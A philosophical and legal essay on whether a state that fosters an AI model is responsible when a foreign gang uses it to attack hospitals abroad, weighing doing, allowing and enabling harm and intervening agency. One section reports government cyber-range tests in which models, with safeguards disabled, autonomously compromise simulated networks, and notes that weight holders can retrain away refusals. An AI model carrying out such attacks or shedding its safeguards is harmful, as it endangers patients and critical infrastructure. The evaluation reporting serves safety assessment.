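# A state's responsibility for harm that others do abroad with AI it developed

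## The question, the three routes abroad, and what "responsible" means

When a state builds or fosters a powerful AI system, people outside its control may obtain it and use it to harm others in countries that had no part in building it. Whether the state must answer for such harm, and for how much of it, is a question for both moral philosophy and international law. Philosophers have long argued about people who supply the means for another's wrong, and lawyers about what a state owes its neighbours for harm that starts on its territory. AI makes the question more pressing because a model is software. A copy costs almost nothing to make, works as well as the original, and can do damage on another continent within hours.

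### One case and three routes

In a simple hypothetical case, a company in state A trains an AI model with A's encouragement. Group B, a criminal gang that works for no government, uses the model to break into hospital networks in country C and shut them down. All the losses, from harm to patients to the cost of rebuilding the computers, total $100 million. Nobody in A wanted the attack, and B could not have carried it out without the model.

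State A is the *developing state*, meaning that someone first built the AI capability in its territory and with its support or permission. If A speeds up AI development to get or stay ahead of a rival, it is also a *racing state*. B is the *misuser*, the person, group or state that uses the capability to do wrongful harm. The patients and hospital owners in C are *third-country victims* because they belong neither to A nor to B's side.

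The case has three versions, which differ in how B got access to the model. In the theft version, B broke into the company's computers and copied the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. In the export version, B was a foreign customer who paid to use the model over the internet while it stayed on the company's servers. In the open-release version, B downloaded weights that the company had published for anyone to download.

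| | Theft | Export | Open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the company consent to B's having the model? | No | Yes, to B as a customer | Yes, to everyone |
| Did it know who B was? | No | It could have asked | No, and it had no means of asking |
| Can it take the capability back? | No | Yes, by closing B's account | No |

There are exceptions. A thief who steals a customer's password instead of the weights loses access once the company resets the password. A foreign buyer who licenses a copy of the weights to run on its own machines is as hard to cut off as someone who stole them. And a customer who expects to lose access can turn to *distillation*, training another model on the outputs of the company's model to reproduce its abilities. The customer still has that new model after the company closes the account.

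Consent matters because it bears on whether A's side took part in giving B the model or only failed to stop B from getting it. Knowledge of the recipient bears on what A's side could have foreseen, since a seller can check a customer's name and purpose. Whether the capability can be withdrawn determines what A can still do after the first hospital goes offline. An exporter that then leaves B's account open has failed a second time. After a theft or an open release, A can do little more than warn C and help with the repairs.

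### How realistic the case is

The case matters mainly if AI models can do such work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before and after release, measures this ability with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish alone. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier range, which simulated a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

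On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results for Zero Energy, the institute's hardest cyber range so far. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than the earlier range, and its builders did not deliberately include a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it in all 12 runs without human help. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost 168 dollars, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, also succeeded in every run that finished, at a median cost of 429 dollars, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

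*Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) describes several ways in which the test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the model refuse or limit help with hacking. The network had automated defences but no security team monitoring it and responding, so the test could not show whether the model would escape detection or do real damage on a live network. A setup error gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended, as if they already had a foothold, though they had no login credentials or internet connection. The network was also smaller than most corporate ones, with no cloud systems or real users. AISI nonetheless regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do. It also supports OpenAI's decision to place the model in its highest category of cyber risk. OpenAI reserves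 that category for models that can, for instance, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when told only the goal.

The missing safeguards matter most for the version in which B bought access, because a paying customer would face them. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for anyone who wants broader access. Someone who holds the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing, so the test is closer to the versions in which B stole or downloaded the model. The download version would probably come later, because AISI found in its 2025 evaluations that open-weight models were six to ten months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. AISI later measured a narrower gap, but would not predict whether open-weight models will match the frontier's most recent jumps.

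168 dollars is very little compared with losses of 100 million dollars, even if B must also pay to obtain the model and to do the work that the test left out. The hospital case is still a forecast, and attacks like it were not yet common in 2026. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that no comparable rise in cyberattacks had appeared. The head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, according to the NCSC's *Cyber chief*.

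### Why the state answers for what companies build

Private companies built all of these models, so C might complain to the company rather than to A. A's own conduct is what raises the question of its responsibility. A government can fund the work, permit it, encourage it, license its sale abroad, or leave it unregulated despite having the power to make rules. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage expects companies to keep leading AI development, but with growing government support, such as subsidies, help with security and faster construction of data centres. Governments also take positions on how models should spread. The political scientist Sarah Kreps notes in the same volume that the United States' AI Action Plan of July 2025 endorsed models with openly available weights.

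These kinds of involvement differ in seriousness. If A's trade ministry reviewed and approved B's order, A made a decision about B. If A paid for half the company's computers, it helped create the model but decided nothing about who would use it. Failure to regulate is the weakest connection, because every state leaves most activities unregulated. It counts against A only where A had good reason to act and could have. None of this makes the company's acts legally A's own, since the law has separate tests for that.

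### Four senses of "responsible"

The encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* reproduces a 1968 story by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart about a sea captain who lost his ship. The captain held the winter storms responsible. A court found him criminally responsible for negligence, other proceedings found him legally responsible for the loss of life and property, and Hart added that he was morally responsible for the deaths. Hart used the story to distinguish responsibility as the duties of a role, as causation, as liability, and as the mental capacity that makes a person answerable at all.

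For a state and its AI, a slightly different division is more useful. A is *causally* responsible if its conduct was among the causes of the harm. It is *blameworthy* if it acted wrongly and has no excuse. It is *liable* if it has to pay for the harm or repair it. It is *internationally responsible* if conduct that the law counts as its own breached one of its obligations under international law. People who argue about whether A is "responsible" for the hospitals often mean different things by the word, and A can be responsible in any one of these senses without being responsible in some of the others.

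Causal responsibility is the easiest kind to establish, but it settles the least. Without A's support there would have been no model and no attack, but the attack also depended on the factory that made the chips, and perhaps on a hospital manager who put off a software update. If A had required the company to guard the weights as well as anyone knew how, and B had got in through a flaw nobody had discovered, A's conduct would still be among the causes, but it would be hard to see what A did wrong. Collins and Lawford-Smith, in *Responsibility for States' Actions*, treat an agent as culpable if it is the author of a wrongful action and has no excuse, and they list reasonable ignorance of the bad effects as one excuse. If A's ministers had instead read warnings about the company's security and pushed ahead for fear of losing time, A would not have that excuse, even though the attack, the victims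 and the 100 million dollars would be the same.

Collins and Lawford-Smith point out that a person can owe a remedy without being culpable, for example because no one else can provide it, and that someone culpable may owe no remedy if they are unable to provide one. According to the Carnegie Council's summary of his theory, the political philosopher David Miller distinguishes responsibility for the results of one's own decisions from responsibility for putting a bad situation right. Brooks's *Remedial Responsibilities Beyond Nations* describes Miller as holding that a nation may have to help others in need even if it neither caused their plight nor did anything morally wrong.

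In the hospital case, that last possibility could be confused with a duty of aid. If A should pay because it is rich and C's patients are desperate, then so should D, an equally rich country that has never built a model. C's more specific complaint is that A should pay because the harm came about through something A built or let others build. A state can accept the duty of aid and reject the complaint, as governments often do when they offer voluntary help after a disaster.

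Legal responsibility does not always coincide with the other kinds. A may deserve blame for encouraging the open release of a dangerous model without having broken any legal duty it owes C. Conversely, suppose that A owes C a duty not to assist such attacks, and that an official in A's export office uses the powers of the post to supply the model to B, against clear orders and knowing what B intends. A can then be responsible under international law even though its leaders did everything one could ask of them.

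### Whether a state can be blamed

The standard defence of blaming states is that a state is an organised agent. Blame still seems to suit persons better, because a state has no conscience and cannot go to prison, and a penalty on it falls on citizens, many of whom may have opposed the policy. Erskine (2001) argues in *Assigning Responsibilities to Institutional Moral Agents* that moral agents are bodies that can deliberate and act, and can therefore respond to ethical guidance, and that institutions may qualify. Erskine adds that an institution must be in a position to carry out the duty in question, which a state that is sovereign only in name may not be. A government that can adopt a national AI strategy, pay for it and revise it after a security warning meets both conditions better than most.

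Whom we blame when we blame a state depends on which people make it up. Collins and Lawford-Smith examine a demanding account on which the members of a group agent must jointly set common goals, form the judgements that guide how they pursue them, and decide who will act. Whether voters do this by electing a government is debatable. The case is stronger for the legislature, executive, courts and civil service taken together. If the state is only these institutions, blaming A for the hospitals means blaming them and the people who run them, though the treasury, and so the taxpayer, still pays. Collins and Lawford-Smith see no contradiction here. Citizens may have to help repair harm they are not culpable for, for example because they benefited from the state's action or authorised the state to act for them.

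Readers who still find collective blame mysterious can hold A to account in another way, by treating it as a legal person. Fleming (2017) explains in *Moral agents and legal persons* that international lawyers mostly see the state as a legal person that acts through individuals, much as a client acts through a lawyer. A client can owe money because of what the lawyer signed, whatever the client's state of mind. Fleming thinks this also helps to explain why international law does not hold states criminally responsible. Fleming (2020) observes that theorists who do regard states as moral agents ascribe debts and duties of reparation to them, but that punishment raises further problems about whether a corporate body can have intentions. The doubt about blame therefore weakens C's claim for 100 million dollars much less than it weakens a demand that A be punished.

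### What racing adds

Racing to develop AI makes it more likely that a state will lose a model to thieves, though a state that develops AI slowly could lose one too. Brundage argues that competition leads companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that in 2025 the leading ones were far from ready to stop skilled state attackers from stealing their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. A racing state adds to this pressure when it tells its companies that the country must not come second, which gives them a reason to put off the security work that would have kept B out.

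The purpose of a race also affects how A may justify racing. A races for the safety and prosperity of its own people. Most of us accept that a government may put its own citizens first when it spends their taxes, for example by building hospitals at home before building any in C. It is much less clear that A may expose C's hospitals to danger for the same reason, when C gets little of the benefit and had no say in the decision.

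A's rush to develop AI could also contribute to an attack by frightening a rival into building a comparable model sooner. Brundage warns that commercial and military competition can make states assume the worst about each other's progress and intentions. With two companies to steal from instead of one, B might take the rival's model. A's contribution to the attack would then depend on two free choices, the rival's decision to build and B's decision to attack, and A would say that it made neither.

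Kreps defends speed because she thinks that the greatest danger is a long period in which states cannot tell how far their rivals have got, and that a faster and more open race would shorten it. Her argument concerns miscalculation between governments, however, and B could attack a hospital without any such miscalculation. It also depends on openness, which competitors have reasons to avoid. She welcomes publishing model weights so that outsiders can inspect them, but that would also give B the model, whereas her proposals to track computing power and audit hardware would not.

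## Enabling harm, as distinct from doing it and allowing it

State A did more than stand by while gang B attacked the hospitals in country C, but it did not attack them itself. Moral philosophers have traditionally divided conduct that leads to harm into *doing* harm and merely *allowing* it, a distinction that affects both whether the conduct can be justified and what the victim is owed. Barry, Lindauer and Øverland, in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, illustrate this with broken arms. We generally think that a person may not break a stranger's arm to save her own, or even to save the arms of two other people. Letting the stranger's arm break for the same reasons seems more acceptable. Someone who breaks an arm must also go to some expense to compensate the victim, while someone who only let it break owes far less, perhaps nothing. If A did harm to C's patients, it will struggle to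 justify that harm by what its own people gained from the race. If A only allowed the harm, its position is close to that of D, the rich country that never built a model.

Neither category fits A well. The philosophers Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland argued for a third category, *enabling* harm, in *Responding to Global Poverty* (2016), a book about what people in rich countries owe the world's poor.

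### Two tests and four carts

Barry and Øverland, in *Are trade subsidies and tariffs killing the global poor?*, sort conduct by two tests. The first is whether the agent was relevant to the harm through something she did, which they call a *relevant action*. The second is whether a *complete causal process*, an intact sequence of events, runs from that action to the harm. An agent does harm if she meets both tests, allows it if she meets neither, and enables it if she meets only the first.

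Four cases, adapted from examples by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, show how the tests work. In each, a cart injures Bill, who is sitting at the bottom of a hill.

| Case | What Sue does | Relevant action? | Complete causal process? | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | The cart stands at the top of the hill, and she pushes it | Yes | Yes | Doing |
| Stay Back | The cart is already rolling, and she does not put a rock in its way | No | No | Allowing |
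| Remove | The cart is rolling towards a rock that would stop it, and she takes the rock away | Yes | No | Enabling |
| Interpose | The cart is rolling, and she puts down a rock that stops Bill from getting out of its way | Yes | No | Enabling |

In Push, energy passes from Sue to the cart and from the cart to Bill. In Remove, energy may pass from Sue to the rock and to whatever the rock hits, but none passes from her through the cart to Bill. Sue can do harm without supplying the energy herself. In a fifth case, Dislodge, a rock holds the cart still at the top of the hill, and Sue takes the rock away. Barry and Øverland call this doing harm because she releases energy stored in the cart, much as someone who opens a dam releases the water onto the town below. Sue moves a rock in both Remove and Dislodge, but only in Remove is the cart already moving when she does so.

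Barry and Øverland's evidence for a third category comes from how people judge the cases, as Woollard explains in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm* (2019). Nearly everyone agrees about Push and Stay Back, and learning what Sue knew or intended does not change their minds. People disagree about Remove, and they are much more willing to call it doing harm if Sue could easily have left the rock alone and knew that Bill would be severely injured.

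Philosophers who recognise only doing and allowing also disagree about Remove. Philippa Foot, who began the modern debate in 1967, held that an agent does harm by starting the sequence of events that leads to it or keeping that sequence going, and allows harm by failing to stop the sequence or by removing a barrier in its path. She called removing a barrier "enabling", but treated it as a kind of allowing. Warren Quinn counted Remove as doing harm because the agent's most direct contribution to the harm is an action, taking the rock away. Bennett also counted it as doing harm, but for a different reason, which was that most of the ways in which Sue could have moved would have left the rock in place and Bill unhurt.

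Both of these uniform rules give odd results. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* describes two of Jeff McMahan's cases, in which a man jumps from a burning building towards a net that a firefighter has set up. If the man's enemy takes the net away, he seems to kill the man. If the firefighter moves it to catch two other people, he seems only to let the man die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* cites Jonathan Schaffer's observation that pulling the trigger of many guns essentially removes a barrier, which lets the bullet fire. Nobody would say that the shooter merely allows the death. A follower of Foot can reply that no threat was under way until the shooter pulled the trigger, but then the distinction depends on when the threat began as well as on the removal of a barrier.

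### Why the difference matters

Barry and Øverland think the three categories differ morally because of what they call *giving rise to cost*. A person gives rise to cost when someone suffers harm because of her location, movements or agency. Bill would have been fine in Push and Remove if Sue had not been there, but her absence would have made no difference to him in Stay Back. In *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, Barry (2019) expresses this as a complaint, "You made it the case that I am now in peril," that victims can make to those who did or enabled the harm but not to those who merely let it happen.

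This explains why enabling is worse than allowing, but not why doing should be worse than enabling, since Sue gives rise to cost in both Push and Remove. To explain that difference, Barry and Øverland argue that people who do harm have more control over whether they give rise to cost than people who only enable harm. For example, Sue's push starts the process, whereas removing the rock hurts nobody unless a cart happens to be coming.

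An agent must give up the most to avoid doing harm, less to avoid enabling it, and least to avoid allowing it. The same order applies to what she must give up afterwards to protect people the harm still threatens. The gaps between the three need not be equal. Barry's *Précis of Responding to Global Poverty* describes duties based on enabling as typically much more stringent than duties based on allowing.

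Barry and Øverland test the order on a case in which someone is about to lose a limb to a runaway cart and has one rock that can stop it. In the first version, a second cart is about to kill Sue. If the agent uses the rock to save her own limb rather than Sue, she allows Sue's death, which seems permissible. In the second version, the rock will work only if she places it on top of an innocent man sitting in a ditch. This would kill him, which is plainly wrong. In the enabling version, the rock is already shielding Sue from the second cart, and the agent takes it away to save her own limb. Barry and Øverland find this plainly wrong too, though perhaps less wrong than crushing the man.

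Many philosophers would reject that last verdict. Matthew Hanser and Samuel Rickless hold that enabling harm without malice is morally equivalent to allowing it, and Woollard does not find it plainly impermissible to take the rock. Hardly anyone thinks that enabling harm is worse than doing it, so the main dispute is whether A's conduct is worse than that of the bystander D. I think Barry and Øverland have the stronger argument here. C's hospitals can complain that they would be treating patients if A had never fostered the model, but they have no such complaint against D. This complaint assumes that nobody else would have supplied B with an equally good model, and Barry accepts that a contributor whose absence would have changed nothing has a less stringent duty.

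### Woollard's objections

Woollard agrees that enabling differs morally from simply standing by, but she treats it as a kind of allowing and doubts that Barry and Øverland have drawn its boundary in the right place. She finds their term "complete causal process" unclear, because they let such a process run either by transferring energy, as in Push, or by releasing it, as in Dislodge, without explaining what the two have in common. She also finds the idea too narrow. A registrar can marry a couple by pronouncing them husband and wife, and a donor can give money through internet banking. In both cases an intact sequence leads from the act to the result, but energy and momentum are irrelevant to it. Barry and Øverland say they do not mean to cover such cases. But an account of AI has to cover them, because an export licence, a download and a command to a server are all acts of this kind. Woollard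 would replace "complete causal process" with the more general "intact sequence", which itself needs explaining.

Her other objection concerns ownership. A boulder is rolling towards Victor, who cannot move, and Victor's car is in its path and would stop it. Bob drives the car away, and the boulder kills Victor. Under Barry and Øverland's tests Bob enables the death, because he only removes a barrier. Woollard says that he *does* harm. We normally expect others to leave our property alone, especially when it is protecting us. She therefore counts the absence of the car as part of the sequence that kills Victor, and Bob caused that absence. If the car had been Bob's own, he would only have allowed the death. To show the moral difference, she supposes that a snake has bitten Bob and that he will die unless he drives to hospital at once. She thinks he may take his own car but not Victor's.

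Barry replies that Bob enables harm in both versions, but that taking Victor's car is a worse way of enabling it because Bob also violates Victor's property rights. Bob would also usually lose more by leaving his own car in place than by leaving Victor's, so driving his own away is easier to justify. Barry's deeper reason is that philosophers cannot find out whether doing harm is worse than allowing it if they have already used moral facts, such as who owns what, to tell the two apart.

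That seems right if the categories are there to explain our moral judgements. But the dispute makes little difference to what Bob owes, since both sides think it much worse to take Victor's car. It does show that calling something "enabling" settles less than one might hope. Woollard applies this lesson to rich countries that negotiate trade deals at poor countries' expense. We need to know whether they acted, whether they removed a barrier, and who had a claim to it.

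### What people say about the carts

Most of this argument rests on philosophers' reactions to invented cases. Barry and colleagues compared those reactions with other people's in three experiments, each with a new group of 240 Americans from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They wrote two versions each of Push, Stay Back, Interpose and Remove. In the culpable version, the agent knew the victim would get hurt and could have avoided it without much sacrifice. In the innocent version, he did not know and nobody could have expected him to. Each participant read only one of the eight stories, so 30 people judged each story in each experiment.

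In the first experiment, participants had to call the story either "doing harm" or "allowing harm". The second experiment added "enabling harm" as a third option. In the third, participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the agent should compensate the victim.

| Case and agent | "Doing", when the choice was doing or allowing | "Enabling", when all three labels were on offer | Agreement that the agent should compensate (1 to 7) |
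|---|---|---|---|
| Push, culpable | 83% | 13% | 6.17 |
| Push, innocent | 57% | 53% | 4.87 |
| Stay Back, culpable | 10% | 20% | 4.27 |
| Stay Back, innocent | 7% | 17% | 2.63 |
| Interpose, culpable | 60% | 53% | 6.00 |
| Interpose, innocent | 40% | 77% | 2.60 |
| Remove, culpable | 63% | 37% | 5.87 |
| Remove, innocent | 20% | 63% | 2.50 |

When participants had only two labels to choose from, their answers for Interpose and Remove fell between those for the clear cases, Push and Stay Back. Across both versions, 70 per cent called Push doing harm, compared with 50 per cent for Interpose, 42 per cent for Remove and 8 per cent for Stay Back. When participants could also choose "enabling", it became the most common answer for both versions of Interpose and of Remove.

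This is good evidence for a third category in the case of Interpose and weaker evidence in the case of Remove. When the agent in Remove was culpable, 37 per cent chose "enabling", 33 per cent "doing" and 30 per cent "allowing", so "enabling" led by only one participant. More seriously, 53 per cent also chose "enabling" for the innocent version of Push, which philosophers regard as doing harm. Some participants may have used the word as a milder term for harm that was not the agent's fault. Verdicts on Push were also less stable than Barry and Øverland's theory suggests. In the first experiment, 43 per cent said that the innocent pusher merely allowed the harm, while 17 per cent said this of the culpable one.

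The compensation ratings are the most relevant to A. When the agent was culpable, the ratings for Interpose, Remove and Push did not differ significantly, and all three were well above Stay Back. When the agent was innocent, Interpose and Remove fell to the level of Stay Back, and only Push stayed high. Participants treated a culpable enabler like someone who did the harm and an innocent enabler like someone who allowed it. This does not quite match the order that Barry and Øverland defend, in which enabling always comes between doing and allowing. The two can still be compatible, because participants rated whether the agent should pay, not how much. Someone could agree that an enabler owes compensation and still think he owes half as much as a doer.

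Surveys like this can show whether a philosopher's reaction is widespread or peculiar to the philosopher. Most defenders of the distinction say that they are explaining common-sense morality, so it would count against them if most people drew no such line. Surveys cannot show that the line is in the right place. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people chose between treatments for a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the certain option was described as "200 people will be saved", 72 per cent chose it. Only 22 per cent chose it when it was described as "400 people will die", although the outcome was the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports work by Fiery Cushman and colleagues in which people's moral judgement of an act affected whether they called it doing or allowing. Anyone who already blames A for the hospitals is therefore likely to say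 that A "did" something to them, and it would be circular to use that impression as evidence that A is to blame.

The experiments also leave out much of the hospital case. None of the stories included a second wrongdoer, a government, or an agent who handed someone a weapon.

### Sorting what a state does

A's conduct could take at least five forms, and they do not all belong in one category. Suppose first that A paid for the computers on which the company trained the model. A is then relevant to the attack through something it did. But no complete process runs from the grant to the hospital network, because the harmful process begins when B launches the attack. Funding the model therefore enables the harm. It is a further question how far B's free choice reduces A's share of responsibility. Enabling is a very wide category that also includes the factory that made the chips, and it would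 be absurd to ask as much of the factory as of a government that had read warnings about the model.

*Selling* is a clearer and more serious case. Barry gives arms sales to a dictatorship as an example of enabling harm, and calls knowingly providing others with the means to do harm "a particularly problematic way" of contributing to it. Barry and Øverland compare this to handing over a loaded gun. I may not give one to someone I have good reason to suspect will kill an innocent person, even if that is the only way to save my own life, but I may decline to stop him from getting the gun elsewhere if stopping him would cost me my life. If A's trade ministry approved B's order despite good reason to suspect B, the ministry is in the position of the person handing over the gun.

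Exporting AI raises a difficulty that selling guns does not, because B's model runs on the company's servers. The commands that shut down the hospitals travel from a data centre in A to a network in C. If a complete causal process is simply a physical one, then one seems to start on the company's own machines. Quinn suggests a way to handle this with the case of a passenger who could stop a train before it runs over someone tied to the track. If the passenger lets the train continue because it is taking him where he wants to go, Quinn says that he kills, since the train is acting as his agent. If he has some other reason and would not mind somebody else stopping the train, he does not kill. The servers are carrying out B's purpose, and the company would presumably be glad if someone cut B off. On that reasoning, B does the harm with the company's machine, and the company enables it. This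 classification may not be final, because Woollard has more recently argued that how the distinction applies to the designers and users of machines depends partly on norms that do not exist yet.

*Publishing* the weights is also an action that leaves B to start the harmful process, so it belongs in the same category as selling them, even though the publisher has never heard of B. What the publisher knew affects how wrong the release was. If the company published the weights and A only encouraged it to, A is one step further from the harm but has still acted.

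*Leaving the model unguarded* is harder to classify, because there are two true explanations of why A was relevant to the theft version of the attack. If we say A was relevant because it fostered the model, which is an action, then A enabled the harm. If we say it was relevant because it did not ensure that anyone protected the weights, which is a failure to act, then A allowed the harm. Woollard complains that Barry and Øverland never explain how to pick out the relevant fact, and the classification here depends on which fact we pick. An action can help explain what happened without being the relevant fact. Playing with a puppy may explain why Woollard is late to collect her children, but the relevant fact about how she treated them is that she failed to turn up.

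The better answer in A's case is that the fostering is the relevant action and the poor security made it wrong. D did not guard the weights either, but nobody would hold that against D, because D had not helped to create anything that needed guarding. The fact that the hospitals would be open if A had never existed does not by itself show that A did more than allow the harm. Shelly Kagan describes a king whose younger brother squanders his inheritance and starves after the king refuses to feed him. The king merely lets his brother die, even though the brother would have had the throne and plenty to eat if the king had never existed.

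Suppose A then learns of the theft and warns nobody. This resembles a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia calls Poisoner. A woman puts poison in a teapot in the morning, and in the afternoon she can still warn the man who is about to drink from it. The philosopher Jason Hanna argues that she must warn him even if she could use the time to save five other people from drowning. Her silence is therefore worse than ordinary cases of allowing harm, because her own earlier act put him in danger. A's act was less serious than poisoning someone, but A also has a stronger reason to warn C's hospitals than D would have if D's spies had found out about the theft.

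*Failing to stop a company* that builds or releases a dangerous model looks like Stay Back, and if A had no other part in the matter, it allowed the harm. But a small change in the facts can change the category. If A repealed a law requiring security checks before release in order to speed up the race, it resembles Sue in Remove. McMahan would probably still call this allowing, since the barrier was A's own and A would have had to keep enforcing it. Barry and Øverland would call it enabling. If the model found a flaw in hospital software and A forbade the software's maker to tell anyone, A resembles Sue in Interpose, because it stopped C from getting out of the way.

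### Does a tool that defeats C's defences resemble Victor's car?

C's hospitals had defences, such as firewalls, passwords and trained staff. Suppose these would have kept B out before the model's release but not afterwards. This looks rather like Drive-Away. The barrier belonged to the victims, who were relying on it, and it no longer protects them because of something A's side did. If Woollard is right about Victor's car, perhaps whoever released the model did harm to the hospitals, and A is involved in something worse than enabling.

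The comparison fails because Bob moved Victor's car, whereas publishing a model leaves the firewall in place and just as strong, and changes only B's ability to get past it. A closer parallel would be giving Victor's enemy a boulder heavy enough to push the car aside. Woollard's argument relies on our expectation that others will leave our property alone, and in the hospital case it is B who fails to do so. Extending her principle to protect a barrier's usefulness as well as the barrier itself would imply that everyone who sells a better bolt cutter does harm to every padlock owner, even those who are never burgled. Releasing the model is therefore still a case of enabling harm, even on Woollard's view of Victor's car.

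Some versions do match Drive-Away. If a company in A sent C's hospitals a software update that switched off their firewall, and B then broke in, the company would have removed the victims' own barrier. The same would be true if a model the company was testing broke into C's network, disabled its alarms and left them off. Woollard would say that the company did harm in both cases, and Barry would call both an especially bad form of enabling. If A's security service had instead been blocking attacks on C's hospitals as a favour, using its own equipment, and decided to stop, A would be like Bob driving off in his own car, and C would have a much weaker complaint.

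Even where the release only enables harm, it matters that the defences were C's own. C had paid for them and was not relying on A's generosity, so saying that C should have taken more care does not excuse the release.

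## Intervening agents: whether another's free choice lessens responsibility

Nobody was driving the carts that rolled towards Bill, so those cases cannot show whether the gang's choice to attack the hospitals lessens A's responsibility. B is an *intervening agent*, someone whose own free act comes between another party's conduct and the harm. The harm to C is *mediated harm*, because A's conduct led to it only through B. Many people feel that B's choice greatly lessens A's responsibility. One of A's ministers might say that criminals shut down the hospitals, and that a government cannot answer for what foreign criminals decide to do.

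### The argument for relief

The minister's reply depends on three premises:

1. B acted freely and knew what it was doing.
2. Nobody else's earlier conduct causes a free act.
3. People answer only for what they cause.

If all three are true, A did not cause the attack. A's conduct could affect the hospitals only through the attack, so A did not cause the harm either and is not responsible for it.

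Lawyers have long reasoned in a similar way. In *Causation in the Law*, H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré defended what philosophers call the *voluntary intervention principle*. They held that a second person's "free, deliberate and informed" intervention normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility, provided that the second person intended the harm or recklessly risked it, and was not acting in concert with the first (quoted in Bazargan-Forward 2016, *Accountability and Intervening Agency*). Kadish (1997), in *Reckless Complicity*, sums up the outlook behind this part of the law as "human actions cause, they are not caused".

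The principle does not fully support the minister's case because it concerns criminal responsibility. C is asking for 100 million dollars, and Kadish notes that mere negligence can be enough for civil liability.

### Was B's choice free?

In the hospital case, B's choice was free. Its members are sane adults who planned the attack, and nobody in A threatened or deceived them. The answer would be less clear if B had told the model only to make money and the model had picked the hospitals itself, because B would not have chosen this particular harm. But if B knew what such a model might do, it would still have recklessly risked that harm, and Hart and Honoré's principle covers reckless interveners too.

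*Novus Actus and Beyond* (du Bois-Pedain, 2021) uses English criminal cases to show that courts have trouble with this premise. In *Kennedy (no 2)*, the House of Lords held that a man who supplied a drug had not caused the user's death, because the user, though an addict craving his next dose, had made a free and informed choice to inject it. In another case, a police officer shot at a suspect and killed the suspect's human shield. The suspect was still held responsible, although the officer fired voluntarily and carelessly enough to make the police liable for negligence. Du Bois-Pedain concludes that courts actually weigh several factors, including whether the later act was foreseeable and whether the first person intended the result. A did not intend the attack on the hospitals, but it is easy to foresee that criminals will use a powerful hacking tool to commit crimes.

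### Can one person cause another's free act?

Taken literally, the second premise requires a very strong view of free will, on which nothing outside a person can influence her decisions. Bazargan-Forward says that Duns Scotus and Jean-Paul Sartre held this view but that few others do. Most philosophers who believe in free will accept that other people can affect what someone takes into account when she decides. Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another’s Free Intentional Action*, gives the example of asking a stranger for directions. The question causes the stranger's answer, although she was free to walk on.

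Bazargan-Forward thinks that critics, above all the legal philosopher Michael Moore, have already answered Hart and Honoré on this point. Moore treats causation as a matter of degree, so A's support could be a cause of the attack, but a smaller one than B's decision. Wright (2024), in *Moore on Causation and Responsibility*, objects that Moore uses degrees of causation to replace all the traditional moral limits on legal responsibility. Measuring what fraction of the attack A caused seems to require first deciding how much A ought to answer for. Moore also denies that omissions are causes, which would help A if C's complaint were only that A failed to guard the weights.

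Even some defenders of the premise do not mean it literally. The English criminal lawyer Glanville Williams, who called his version the *autonomy doctrine*, meant it as a rule for assigning responsibility. According to du Bois-Pedain, he conceded that it is not a scientific theory and that researchers can study the causes of human behaviour like those of anything else. The premise is false if "cause" has its everyday meaning. If the minister follows Williams and uses the word to mean "cause in the way that makes one responsible", the argument is circular, because the premise then assumes that A is not responsible for B's free act, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

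### Do people answer only for what they cause?

The lawyers who accept that one person cannot cause another's free act reject the premise that we are responsible only for what we cause. On Williams's view, someone who helps a burglar does not cause the burglary, which is why the law needs separate rules for punishing the helper. Jimmy Doyle combined the same views in a debate about whether George W. Bush and Tony Blair bore any blame for the London bombings of July 2005. He argued that they could not have contributed causally to what the bombers freely did. But he also held, as quoted in Chris Bertram's *Jimmy Doyle on human agency* (2005), that "we are responsible for more than we cause", for example when we tempt, incite or predictably enrage someone.

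The minister can fall back on the more modest position that A answers for what it causes and for wrongs it deliberately helps others commit, but not for wrongs it merely risks helping. English and American criminal law take roughly this position. A practical reason for it is that people could hardly do business if they had to worry about every crime a customer might commit. Williams thought it absurd that a taxi driver could become a criminal merely because he suspects his passenger is on the way to commit a crime.

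Kadish replies that the law already punishes people for recklessly causing harm, and this has not made ordinary life impossible. A person is reckless only if she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and if doing so departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. A taxi driver with a vague suspicion does not meet that standard, but a father does if he gives his car keys to a son who can barely drive and who he knows takes wild risks. If the son kills someone, Kadish sees no principled reason for the father to escape liability, though most of us would blame him less than the son. Kadish does not want legislators to act on this, because he thinks America already punishes too much.

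In Kadish's view, an ethic of individualism remains, according to which another person's wrong is not mine unless I choose to take part in it. He admits that he does not find this convincing "on a rational level" and suspects that it is a product of evolution. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler called the idea that intervening agency matters "an intuition in search of a foundation". This widespread intuition may be correct even if no one has found its foundation, but it is a poor reason to leave C's hospitals with the whole loss if A's ministers had read warnings about the company's security and ignored them.

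### When harm counts as mediated

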